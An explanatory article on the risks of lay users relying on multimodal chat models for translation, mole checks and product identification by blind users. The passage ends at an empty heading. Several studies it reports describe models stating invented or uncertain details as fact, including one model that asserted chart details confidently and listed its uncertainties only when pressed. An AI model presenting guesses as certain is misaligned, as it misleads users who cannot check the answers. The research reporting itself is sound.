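# Risks of relying on multimodal AI models for tasks beyond the user's own expertise

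## Multimodal chat models and what it means to rely on them

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, accepted only typed text when it launched in 2022. Most of the models behind it now also process photographs or speech, and some reply aloud. People ask these services questions as lay users, meaning people without training in the field they are asking about. The term depends on the question, so a cardiologist is a lay user when asking about Polish grammar.

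Three examples show people relying on multimodal chat models for tasks beyond their own expertise. An English speaker wants to share an official COVID-19 notice with a neighbour who reads only Spanish. She asks a chat model to translate it and must then decide whether to send a text she cannot read. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes an experiment built around this situation. A man thinks a mole on his forearm has darkened since last summer, so he photographs it and asks a chat model whether it is dangerous. A traveller at a pharmacy in Lisbon uses a phone to translate aloud between English and the pharmacist's Portuguese, and can follow only the English half of the conversation.

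### How an image or a sound reaches a language model

The core of a chat model is a language model, a network that takes a string of tokens and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a small piece of text, in many schemes about three quarters of an English word (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). The software first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network processes all the vectors together and outputs the probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete.

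The vectors in this procedure do not have to come from words, and multimodal models also use vectors made from other inputs, such as images. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model that does this. A vision encoder, a network that other developers had already trained on images, converts the man's photograph into a sequence of vectors. A second, much smaller network, the projector, converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors. The man's typed question sits in the input sequence next to a run of placeholders for the picture, which the software overwrites with the projected image vectors. The language model then processes picture and question as one sequence and generates its answer token by token, as it would for text alone.

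The image vectors are a compressed version of the photograph. The model in *InteractiveOmni* (2025) turns an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 64 visual tokens, an average of one for each 56-by-56-pixel area. A mole that fills the frame gets many tokens, but a whole line of small print on a medicine box, photographed from arm's length, may get only one or two. Designers can preserve finer detail by using more tokens, which slows the model somewhat. However many they use, the language model works only from what the encoder passes on, and these steps produce no written record of what the encoder kept, so the user has nothing to inspect between the photograph and the answer.

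Models process sound in much the same way. An audio encoder cuts the recording into short stretches and turns each into a vector, and an adapter fits the vectors to the language model. The encoder produces 50 vectors per second of sound in *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), 25 in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) and 6.25 in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), so ten seconds of the pharmacist's Portuguese become 500, 250 or about 62 vectors. Even the lowest rate exceeds the number of words people ordinarily speak in a second, so the vectors can also carry features of the voice that spelling does not record.

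### Chain and direct designs for speech

A developer who wants a chat model to hold a spoken conversation can build a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser converts the traveller's words into a transcript, the language model generates a written answer from it, and a speech synthesiser turns that answer into a voice. The language model receives only the transcript, so it can't check the original audio. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" where the pharmacist said "fifty", the model translates "fifteen". The transcript also omits tone and hesitation unless the recogniser marks them. However, the chain leaves a written record of both the question and the answer, which an app can show on the screen.

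The alternative is a model that handles sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes an early commercial example, a single network that processes text, audio, images and video and generates text, audio and images. GPT‑4o replied to speech after 320 milliseconds on average, close to the pace of human conversation. Because the network receives the sound itself, a worried or sarcastic tone can affect the answer. The model does not need a transcript, but one may still exist, since OpenAI ran its safety filter over text transcriptions of the model's input and output. Such a transcript is a separate interpretation of the recording and does not show what the model worked from.

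Many published designs lie between the two. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) gives the steps of a common one, the Thinker–Talker architecture, in a compact notation. Write *x* for the recorded speech and *E* for the audio encoder. The Thinker, which is the language model, generates a sequence of response tokens *t* from the encoded sound:

*t* = Thinker(*E*(*x*))

The Talker, a second network, turns each response token *t*ⱼ into a run of audio tokens *z*ⱼ:

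*z*ⱼ = Talker(*t*ⱼ)

A decoder then converts the audio tokens into speech. Such a system produces a text answer as an intermediate step but no transcript of the question. Text and speech output can also alternate, as in InteractiveOmni, which produces 25 speech tokens after every five text tokens so the voice starts before the answer is complete.

In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker receives features of the incoming audio and video, partly so that a spoken translation can keep the original speaker's rhythm and timbre. The traveller could therefore hear a pharmacist's impatience in the English translation, whereas a chain with a standard synthetic voice would convey only the words.

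### What people can now ask, and how often they do

Typing a question takes some knowledge. To describe a mole usefully, the man would have to know which features matter. A visitor to Tbilisi who cannot read Georgian script can hardly type out a sign. A photograph removes both obstacles and lets people ask about things they cannot name, such as a dashboard light or a loose tablet. Speech input helps people who do not read or write, and people who hear a language but cannot spell it or even tell where one word ends.

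When a model accepts audio, users can also ask it about the speaker. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o to hedge its answer when asked what accent a person has, and to refuse when asked how intelligent the person is, because intelligence cannot be determined from a recording.

These inputs shift the work of observing and describing from the user to the model. Doing that work could help users catch the model's mistakes, because they had to look closely first. A man who has just typed that his mole is round and evenly brown will probably notice if the reply discusses a ragged edge, but if he only took a photo, he may never have looked closely enough to notice.

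Chatterji and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used a language model to sort messages by topic, taking one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Translation accounted for 4.5% of the messages. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if translation's share was the same that month, they made more than 100 million translation requests a day. The sample leaves out business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18 and people who had not logged in.

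Figures for images are less precise because they combine making images with analysing them. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia messages grew from 2% of the total in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the share at 7.8%, with more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia. The jumps followed the release of new image generators. The share of messages that ask what a photograph shows must be smaller, though some of these may be counted in other categories. The scheme sorts messages by topic, so a question about a photographed mole could count as health advice. It also has no category for voice, and neither publication gives a figure for spoken conversation.

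Surveys measure how many people use chatbots rather than how many messages they send. About half of U.S. adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, compared with a third in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and one in ten for emotional support, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. It does not distinguish between submitting photographs and typing questions.

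### Reliance and trust

Relying on a model means acting on its answer, however the user feels about the model. The woman relies on the translation when she sends it. Trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as the willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and uses reliance to refer to whether people act on that party's advice.

People's trust in a model often doesn't match their reliance on it. The traveller may think poorly of the app but still follow its instructions for taking the tablets, because nobody in the shop speaks English. Because the notice mentions doses, the woman may ask a bilingual colleague to read it first, even if she thinks highly of her chat model. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do with a particular answer. The distinction matters particularly for speech, because a humanlike voice could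 raise trust without improving the answers. OpenAI had outside testers examine anthropomorphism, among other risks, in GPT‑4o.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The table lists the four possible outcomes, with the names from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) in brackets.

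| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Underreliance (detrimental override) |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective override) |

As Ki and colleagues point out, a translation comes without a recommendation to use it, so the user decides for herself whether to send the Spanish version of a notice. For translation, "right" therefore has to mean good enough for the purpose. A version that would do for a chat about the weather may be wrong for a notice about medicine. Rejecting a wrong answer also helps more in some cases than in others. If the man dismisses a wrong answer about his mole, he still does not know what the mole is, though he can still ask a doctor.

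### Why overall accuracy hides overreliance

Suppose three people each have 100 notices translated. The first two use a model that translates 75 of them well enough, and the third uses a better model that translates 95 well enough. These numbers are made up for the example.

| | Sends everything (75 good) | Holds some back (75 good) | Sends everything (95 good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good translations sent | 75 | 60 | 95 |
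| Good translations held back | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Bad translations sent | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Bad translations held back | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| **Right decisions** | **75** | **75** | **95** |
| **Share of bad translations sent** | **100%** | **40%** | **100%** |

The first two people make the same number of right decisions, but one lets through every bad translation and the other fewer than half. Whether the cautious sender did better depends on how harmful a bad translation is compared with a delay, because she also delayed 15 notices that were fine. The person with the better model has by far the best total, but this is entirely due to the model, since she catches no errors herself. If she moves on to a language that the model handles badly, she will not catch its errors there either.

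*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. It therefore treats accepting everything from an accurate system as mere compliance. A single good decision cannot establish that someone has this ability, since a person who accepts everything will often be right. Establishing it takes a series of decisions, including some where the system's answer is wrong.

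Several common measures also fail to isolate overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the model's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure how much advice influences people, which can be good or bad depending on the advice. Other researchers compare the accuracy of people using the model with that of people working alone, which doesn't measure overreliance at all.

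*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that also records what the user decided before seeing the advice. Under this scheme, overreliance means that the user was right, the model was wrong, and the user switched to the model's answer. This isolates the harm from the advice and suits people who can form their own view, but it fits lay users badly. The woman has no Spanish version of her own to switch from. The man may have guessed that his mole was harmless. If the model wrongly confirms his guess, he has not switched, so the scheme does not count his case as overreliance, although he is acting on a wrong answer. The broader definition, accepting a wrong answer, covers both cases.

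## What a person needs in order to check an answer

To check a model's answer about a particular input, such as a notice, a photograph or a recording, a person needs to have access to the input, understand the output, and know the standard that makes an output right for that input. The standard for a translation is that it means the same as the original. For a diagnosis from a photograph, it is medical knowledge about which visible features go with which conditions. Some standards are so ordinary that people apply them without noticing. For example, anyone who has the bus timetable and can read it can check a model's answer about the last bus.

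### Cases where one requirement is missing

A blind cook photographs a tin from his cupboard and asks a chat model what it is. The model replies "chopped tomatoes". He knows the reply is right if the label says chopped tomatoes, but he can't see the label or the photograph. The tone of the reply doesn't help him either. Experts gathered by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) agreed that AI can sound sure of itself while describing an image wrongly. If the photograph never reached the model and the reply was made up without it, he would have no sign of that. He could still shake the tin, and the 26 blind people in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) described using non-visual skills, other devices and sighted helpers for such checks.

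The woman with the COVID-19 notice has the English text and knows that the Spanish version must give the same dates, doses and instructions. She therefore has a standard for checking the translation, but she can't read Spanish. If a bilingual friend told her exactly what the Spanish said, she could find the mistakes herself. Back-translation is an attempt to provide the meaning of the Spanish text by machine.

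The man with the mole has better access than anyone, since he can look at the mole itself, and he understands the answer "this looks benign." But he doesn't know which features matter or how unusual a mole has to look before a doctor would worry, and he can't learn this by looking harder. His gap is probably the easiest of the three to overlook, because his picture is clear and the answer is in plain English, while the woman knows she can't read the translation.

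Specialists can also lack a standard to check an answer against. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) concerns biologists who use an AI agent to analyse images of their own tissue samples. Running the agent's code shows whether the code works, but to judge whether the analysis is scientifically appropriate, the biologist may have to know the specimen and compare the result with the tissue images.

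### A bilingual reader and a blurred photograph

A person who has the source text and reads both languages can still miss a mistranslated technical term. Suppose a man who grew up with English and Spanish uses a chat model to translate his mother's drug leaflet. The tablets are "extended-release" in the English text and "liberación retardada" in the Spanish. Both phrases suggest a tablet that works more slowly than usual, so the translation looks right to him. But "liberación retardada" means delayed release, where the tablet holds back the drug for a while before releasing it. An extended-release tablet releases the drug gradually over many hours, and the Spanish term for that is "liberación prolongada". He would miss this error even though he would catch a missing "not" or a dose changed from 50 mg to 15 mg.

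The bilingual colleague can read a technical phrase aloud without knowing exactly what it means in the leaflet. This could be described as not knowing the standard for technical terms or as not fully understanding the output, because the two requirements overlap for technical language. The distinction matters little here, since a Spanish-speaking pharmacist could help him either way. The case shows that a bilingual colleague, though an obvious person to ask about a translation, can check some parts of a medical text much better than others.

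The second case is a dermatologist who receives a blurred photograph of a mole, along with a model's answer that it is benign. She understands the answer, knows the standard, and has the same file the model received, but the photograph doesn't show the mole's edge or colours well enough to settle the question. Access to the input therefore includes access to both what the model received and what the question is about. The two usually go together, but here she has only the first.

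She is still much better off than the man who took the picture, because she can tell that it doesn't support a firm answer. She can reject "benign" as unsupported without knowing what the mole is, and ask for a sharper photograph. The model should have declined to answer, and it takes training to recognise that.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

For many tasks, people can check an answer that they could never have produced. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so finding the right one by trial takes hours, but trying a suggested combination takes a few seconds. Producing an answer often means searching through many candidates, while checking means applying a test to one candidate, which is quick when the person already has the test.

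*Automation and Validation* (2025), a blog post, describes two easy ways to test an answer. A consistency check tests a condition that any correct answer must meet, such as a transaction's inputs equaling its outputs. Failing the check proves an answer wrong, but a wrong answer can still pass. A certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm a result with far less work than it took to find. For example, someone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm that 8,051 is not prime. According to the post, AI output is plausible because of how it is produced, so its plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct.

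Checking an answer sometimes takes as much work as producing it, or more. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing whether it works takes years.

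Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but lay users lose this advantage with both translation and diagnosis from a photograph, for different reasons. Checking a translation means comparing two meanings, which takes knowledge of both languages, and that is most of what a translator needs. Someone who reads Spanish well but writes it badly still saves work by checking a translation instead of writing one. A user who reads no Spanish can confirm that a notice's telephone number and dates appear in the translation, but can't tell what the sentences around them mean.

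The man wants to know whether the mole is dangerous. There are only two possible answers, so producing one is easy, and all the difficulty lies in judging which is right. Checking the model's answer means making the diagnosis again. A doctor can remove the mole and have a laboratory examine it, and the result would serve as something like a certificate, but the chat model's reply doesn't include one.

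*Unbelievable AI*, a column by the computer scientist Felienne Hermans, borrows the programmer Hillel Wayne's rule of thumb that people should use AI when an answer is hard to come up with but they can verify it themselves. Hermans argues that translation fails this rule because the user ends up responsible for a text she can't understand. Yet she sometimes uses AI to translate her own Dutch columns into English, which she speaks fluently. Whether a task meets the rule therefore depends on who is using the AI, even when the translation request is the same.

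People don't always feel that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a pilot study in which about 22 people rated their own abilities. For simple problems, all of them said they could work out the solution, and 86.4% said they could verify an AI's answer. For complex problems, those figures fell to 63.6% and 59.1%, a difference of about one person. This is weak evidence, and it concerns confidence rather than skill, but it doesn't support the idea that people who can't solve a problem will usually feel able to check an answer to it.

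### How pictures, speech and foreign languages change checking

The table compares what a lay user can do with material in four forms. The typed text is in a language she reads.

| | Typed text | A picture | Speech | Text in a language she can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reread it** | Yes, as often as she likes | She can look again, if she can see | Only if someone recorded it | She can look again but learns nothing new |
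| **Search for it** | She can paste any phrase into a search engine | Image search finds lookalikes, and a word search needs her own description | She needs a transcript first, which may contain the mistake | She can paste a phrase, but may be unable to read the results |
| **Quote it to someone** | She can copy the exact words | She can send the picture, but may not know which part the answer rests on | She can play a recording, or repeat the words from memory | She can copy the words without knowing which ones matter |
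| **Test it one sentence at a time** | Yes | She can hold each sentence of the answer against the picture, for things she recognises | She can try, while the next sentence is already under way | Only with help from a speaker or another translation |

A sighted person can check a description of a photograph by comparing the two claim by claim. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, measured how well people do this. They paired images with short descriptions, many containing exactly one wrong word, and asked 40 volunteers to find the word or leave the item blank if everything matched. Five people judged each pair, with 15 seconds to respond. For one picture, everyone caught the false claim that a cloudy sky was "cloudless", but only one in five caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response time for the boat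 was 2.3 seconds, which suggests that many people hardly looked.

The researchers classed 351 errors as obvious, meaning that at least four of the five judges found them, and 219 as elusive, which usually meant that no more than two did. These counts don't show how often users miss errors in ordinary life, because the researchers told the model to speculate boldly and forbade it to answer "unclear". The short time limit also made the task harder. But these volunteers missed many errors even though they had the picture, could read the text and needed mostly everyday knowledge, which suggests that a person who meets the three requirements can check an answer but still has to look carefully for errors.

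Better models may leave errors that are harder to find. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an open image model for accuracy and raised its score on their test from 61% to 77%. When people were shown sentences the model had got wrong, they detected 70% of the errors it made before the training and 60% of those it made afterwards. When the researchers instead used a training method that penalised hard-to-spot errors more heavily, accuracy reached 79% and detection 77%. The study used only ten judges and 100 wrong sentences from each version of one fairly small model. The detection rates cover only wrong sentences, so they don't show whether people also rejected correct ones more often.

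### Does non-text input make answers harder to check?

The differences in the table suggest an argument about pictures and sound in general:

1. To check an answer, a person has to compare it piece by piece with the input or with an independent source.
2. Typed text already comes in pieces that she can copy, search for and compare, because it consists of words.
3. A picture or a recording does not come in words. Somebody has to describe or transcribe it first, and may do so wrongly.
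4. When she gives the picture or recording straight to a multimodal model, the model takes over that step and leaves her no reliable record of it.
5. So an answer about a picture or a recording is harder to check than an answer to the same question in typed words.

The first premise is too strong, because experts often recognise things without analysing them part by part. A dermatologist, for example, can see that an answer is wrong before she can list her reasons. The third premise doesn't matter where the user can recognise the thing herself. If a model's answer describes the red car in her photograph as green, she needs no description to know that this is wrong. The argument is therefore strongest where the user couldn't have described the input herself, as with a mole or a sign in Georgian script.

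She can ask the model to describe the photograph before answering, then compare the description with the photograph. This may expose a crude mistake, but it doesn't fully answer the fourth premise, because the description is also the model's output and the answer may not depend on it.

A more serious objection is that people who type their questions may also be unable to check the answers. Suppose a tenant asks a chat model whether her landlord may keep her deposit to pay for repainting. She typed the facts herself and the answer is in plain English, but she doesn't know whether it describes the law correctly. She is as stuck as the man with the mole, and so is someone who types a list of symptoms. Typing a question doesn't give either of them the standard they need to check the answer.

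The objection rules out any general claim that lay users can check typed answers but not answers about pictures, though the two cases here still differ. The tenant can at least notice if the answer gets her facts wrong. The man with the mole gave the model a photograph, and the model may misread the colour or the edge before any medical reasoning begins. This adds a source of error that he is poorly equipped to notice.

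Text also makes it easier to find an outside standard for judging an answer, though this only helps people who use one. If the tenant's answer names a law, she can look it up, or send the whole exchange to an advice service that will see exactly what she saw. The man can search for "ragged border mole" and find good medical pages, but to use them he has to decide whether his own mole has a ragged border, which is partly why he needed a doctor.

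### What people do with text-only answers

In August 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 U.S. adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Each question came with an answer from a made-up AI system, "Theta", which was wrong half the time, though the participants didn't know this. The researchers gave some answers a paragraph of explanation, some three links to web pages, some both and some neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves.

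| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. The overall level of acceptance is less informative because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often matched what people would have guessed. That is probably why participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

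Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who didn't open one. Participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so, which could explain some of the gap. The linked pages were relevant and tended to be accurate, but even after opening one, 63% gave Theta's wrong answer.

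Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the figures given were about 213 million people out of 430 million, roughly half. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Brazil. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. There were only three contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

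Checking an answer for contradictions takes only careful reading, and it works equally well when the answer is about a photograph. If a reply describes a mole as perfectly round and then warns about its uneven shape, the man can spot the contradiction. The woman with the Spanish notice can't, because the contradiction would be in Spanish. An answer in a language the reader doesn't know is therefore harder to check this way than an answer about a picture.

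In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people talked freely with ChatGPT about questions that included some on health or law, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. There were too few cases to show whether health and law are worse than other subjects.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) allowed outside searches, which Kim and colleagues had ruled out but most people can make in real life. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three, and a browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. Some participants still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some always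 checked and others never did. A warm tone made participants agree more with wrong answers. Consulting a second AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. Participants earned £0.10 per question for trivia that mattered little to them, so people may check more when their own health or money is at stake.

Participants also made little use of sources in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), hovering over or clicking references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot in the study. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high regardless. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

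Sources may help more when they lead directly to the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claim about a dataset to the analysis behind it, in two experiments with 90 people each. When every claim was correct, people tended to rate claims with citations as more accurate. When some claims contained errors, people appeared to rate the wrong claims as less accurate if they came with citations than if they came with code or nothing. Both effects are in the right direction, though the experiments measured people's ratings rather than their decisions.

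Developers can also show how confident a model is, but Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people disagree about what such a figure means. Of the eight people they interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer for her. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw. That scepticism may protect some of them, but they would still need a way to identify the wrong answers.

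Lack of knowledge may even stop people from trying to check an answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, attributes most failures to check to a lack of expertise in the subject, although only 3% of its participants explained why they had not checked. One participant said he was more likely to verify an answer the less he could judge it from his own knowledge and the more a mistake would matter. That is sensible for a typed question about tenancy law, where there is something to look up, but the man with the mole would need another person to check the answer for him.

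### Verification disability and compelled reliance

*Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) introduced two terms for situations in which people can't check what a model gives them. Elavsky and Bearfield were writing about blind people who ask a model to describe a chart, but they meant the terms to apply more widely. "Verification disability" occurs when a model gives someone information without adequate means of testing it. The term follows the social model of disability, which locates the barrier in a person's surroundings rather than in her body. "Compelled reliance" occurs when users have no reasonable alternative to trusting the model's results entirely.

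The first term makes it easier to look for remedies that don't require changing the user. The three requirements describe what a person lacks, so they can make the problem seem to be hers. If the author of a chart also publishes its numbers in a table that a screen reader can read aloud, a blind reader gains access to the input without any change in her eyesight. Likewise, the woman with the notice could judge the Spanish version if the health authority supplied a translation that a professional had already checked.

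Whether a person is compelled to rely on a model also depends on what else they could do. The man with the mole can't check the model's answer, but he can see a doctor, so nothing compels him to rely on it. The traveller at the pharmacy in Lisbon can't check the translation and may have nobody else to ask. Elavsky and Bearfield write of trust, but the situation forces him to rely on the translation whether or not he trusts it.

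Elavsky and Bearfield argue that compelled reliance arises when models are mostly right. Someone who always distrusts a mostly correct system does worse overall than someone who always trusts it, so trusting it is generally more reasonable, even though people will then accept an occasional wrong answer. This argument compares only those two policies, but a blind reader might accept a model's description of a chart in a magazine and ask a colleague about one in her pension statement. Elavsky and Bearfield themselves recommend asking a friend, using a data table, or using sonification, which turns data into sound. How far people are compelled to rely on a model therefore depends on how slow or expensive the alternatives are.

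To show what can go wrong, they played a version of telephone, the game in which people whisper a message from one to the next. They started with Elavsky's 2017 chart of how much money Americans lose each year to different kinds of theft. Its bars hang downwards to suggest loss, and the bar for wage theft by employers is labelled ">19", for more than 19 billion dollars. They asked a model to describe the chart, then gave only the description to a new chat and asked for a chart based on it. They repeated both steps and had a model describe the last chart. They used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2024 and 2025.

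The later versions dropped the "greater than" sign. ChatGPT's later charts put wage theft at 19.1 billion dollars, and Claude's put it at exactly 19 billion. Claude's last description also gave 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 0.5 billion for the other four kinds of theft, where the original had 5.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 0.34. The bars also ended up pointing upwards. Each number is plausible, and a reader with only the description would have no reason to question it.

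Elavsky and Bearfield don't present this as a controlled experiment. They used one chart and set out to provoke failures, so their results show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. The original chart misspells a source, the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF". The paper reports that both models immediately corrected this without comment, but ChatGPT's first description in the appendix transcripts repeats "EPF". When the researchers later asked for a description for a blind user, both models incorrectly expanded the abbreviation to "Economic Policy Foundation".

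The researchers also challenged Claude as a suspicious blind user might, writing that its description of the original chart was inaccurate and asking what was missing. Claude agreed and attributed the problem to a part of the red bar that was not visible. Its next description had the bar running off the top of the image, although the bars in the original point down. After two more complaints, Claude responded with a request for the user to point out the errors. The researchers answered that they were blind and could not. Claude then offered to list what it was uncertain about, and the list included the colours, the relative sizes of the bars and whether the picture was a bar chart at all. Its earlier replies had presented the bars, their colours and their sizes as fact.

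## Wrong or missing information from pictures

A model's answer about a photograph can be wrong in several ways that the user can't tell apart. If the blind cook photographs a second tin, the model may misread a clear label and answer "peaches" when the tin holds pears. It may name the pears correctly but add a detail that the label doesn't give, such as "no added sugar". If his thumb covers the label, the model may name a product anyway. If the upload fails, the model may still describe a tin despite receiving no picture, an error researchers call a mirage.

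These failures have different remedies. The cook can move his thumb and take another picture if the first was inadequate, or send the picture again if it never arrived. Neither helps much when the model misreads clear print. But he hears a product name stated confidently each time, so he can't tell which remedy he needs, or whether he needs one.

A correct answer can still leave out the detail the user wanted. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI to describe pictures. Respondents rated how often they met each kind of error when identifying products, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing critical information scored highest at 3.8, followed by inaccurate descriptions (3.2), extra wrong details (3.0) and completely made-up descriptions (2.7). One person's app said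 that a product was beans but not which kind. However, people can only report the errors they discover, and they may never find out that a detail was invented, whereas they will notice if one they were waiting for is missing.

The respondent who experienced the mix-up of pears and peaches has a husband who is very allergic to peaches. Another respondent suspected a problem with a medicine only because the prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Even so, more than 45% of respondents said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read a medication label. More than half rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product description.

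### Blurred, cropped and rotated photographs

Garg and colleagues then measured how much photo quality matters. They selected 1,859 pictures, each showing a single packaged product, from a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. Four models described every picture from the same prompt, and four researchers judged all 7,436 descriptions. They counted a description as right only if it gave the correct product, brand and variety.

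| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fault** | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| **Any fault** | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| **One fault** | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| **Several faults** | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 was right 78.3% of the time when a photograph's only fault was blur, 83.6% when it was poor framing and 89.1% when it was rotation. In the researchers' statistical model, blur cut the odds of a right answer by 88.3%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the fall in accuracy is smaller. For GPT-4.1 and an ordinary package, the cut corresponds to a fall from about 97% right to about 82%.

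Large print is easier to read than small print in a blurred photo. Shown a blurred photo of a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends, Llama identified the sweets as "Lemon Head" and missed "Chewy" and "& Friends". Flavours, ingredients and doses are usually in the smaller print, so a model working from a poor photo tends to miss the details that determine whether someone can safely eat or take the product.

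The researchers had discarded every photograph whose product they could not identify themselves, so the pictures in the test contained the answer and the models failed to extract it. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have made them less likely to express doubt. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better on the same pictures.

A blind user also has trouble telling a good photograph from a poor one. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Some apps warn that a picture is unclear, but only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a picture was unclear. One respondent said it was hard to work out whether the lighting, the placement or the angle was at fault. The man with the mole can see that his picture is blurred, but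 he may not know how sharp it has to be.

### Questions that the picture cannot answer

If a picture doesn't contain the answer, the model should decline to give one. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do. The researchers surveyed 106 people about how they use such tools and what goes wrong, then built five sets of tasks from the replies and tried them on twelve models. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), an article based on an interview with co-author Anders Søgaard, gives the number of models as thirteen.

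The tasks included reading Braille from a photograph, recognising equipment that blind people use and answering questions in languages other than English. Most models struggled with Braille. They recognised everyday objects more easily than assistive equipment, and some replied in English to questions in another language. Several described pictures with cultural content reasonably well in general terms but left out names, symbols or text that conveyed the main point.

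The researchers also included tasks where the image or video contained too little information for a reliable answer, to see whether the models would refrain from answering. According to Hildebrandt, the models often answered without signalling any uncertainty. Søgaard said in the interview that the models repeatedly give their most confident answers to the hardest questions, even when the material is insufficient.

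These were freely available models, so the results may not apply to a photograph sent to a commercial chat service. But there is little sign that newer models have closed the gap for blind users in general. *VIABench*, a later test built on videos collected from blind people, found that current models still struggle to give them comprehensive support, especially when they need a timely warning.

### Pictures that never arrived

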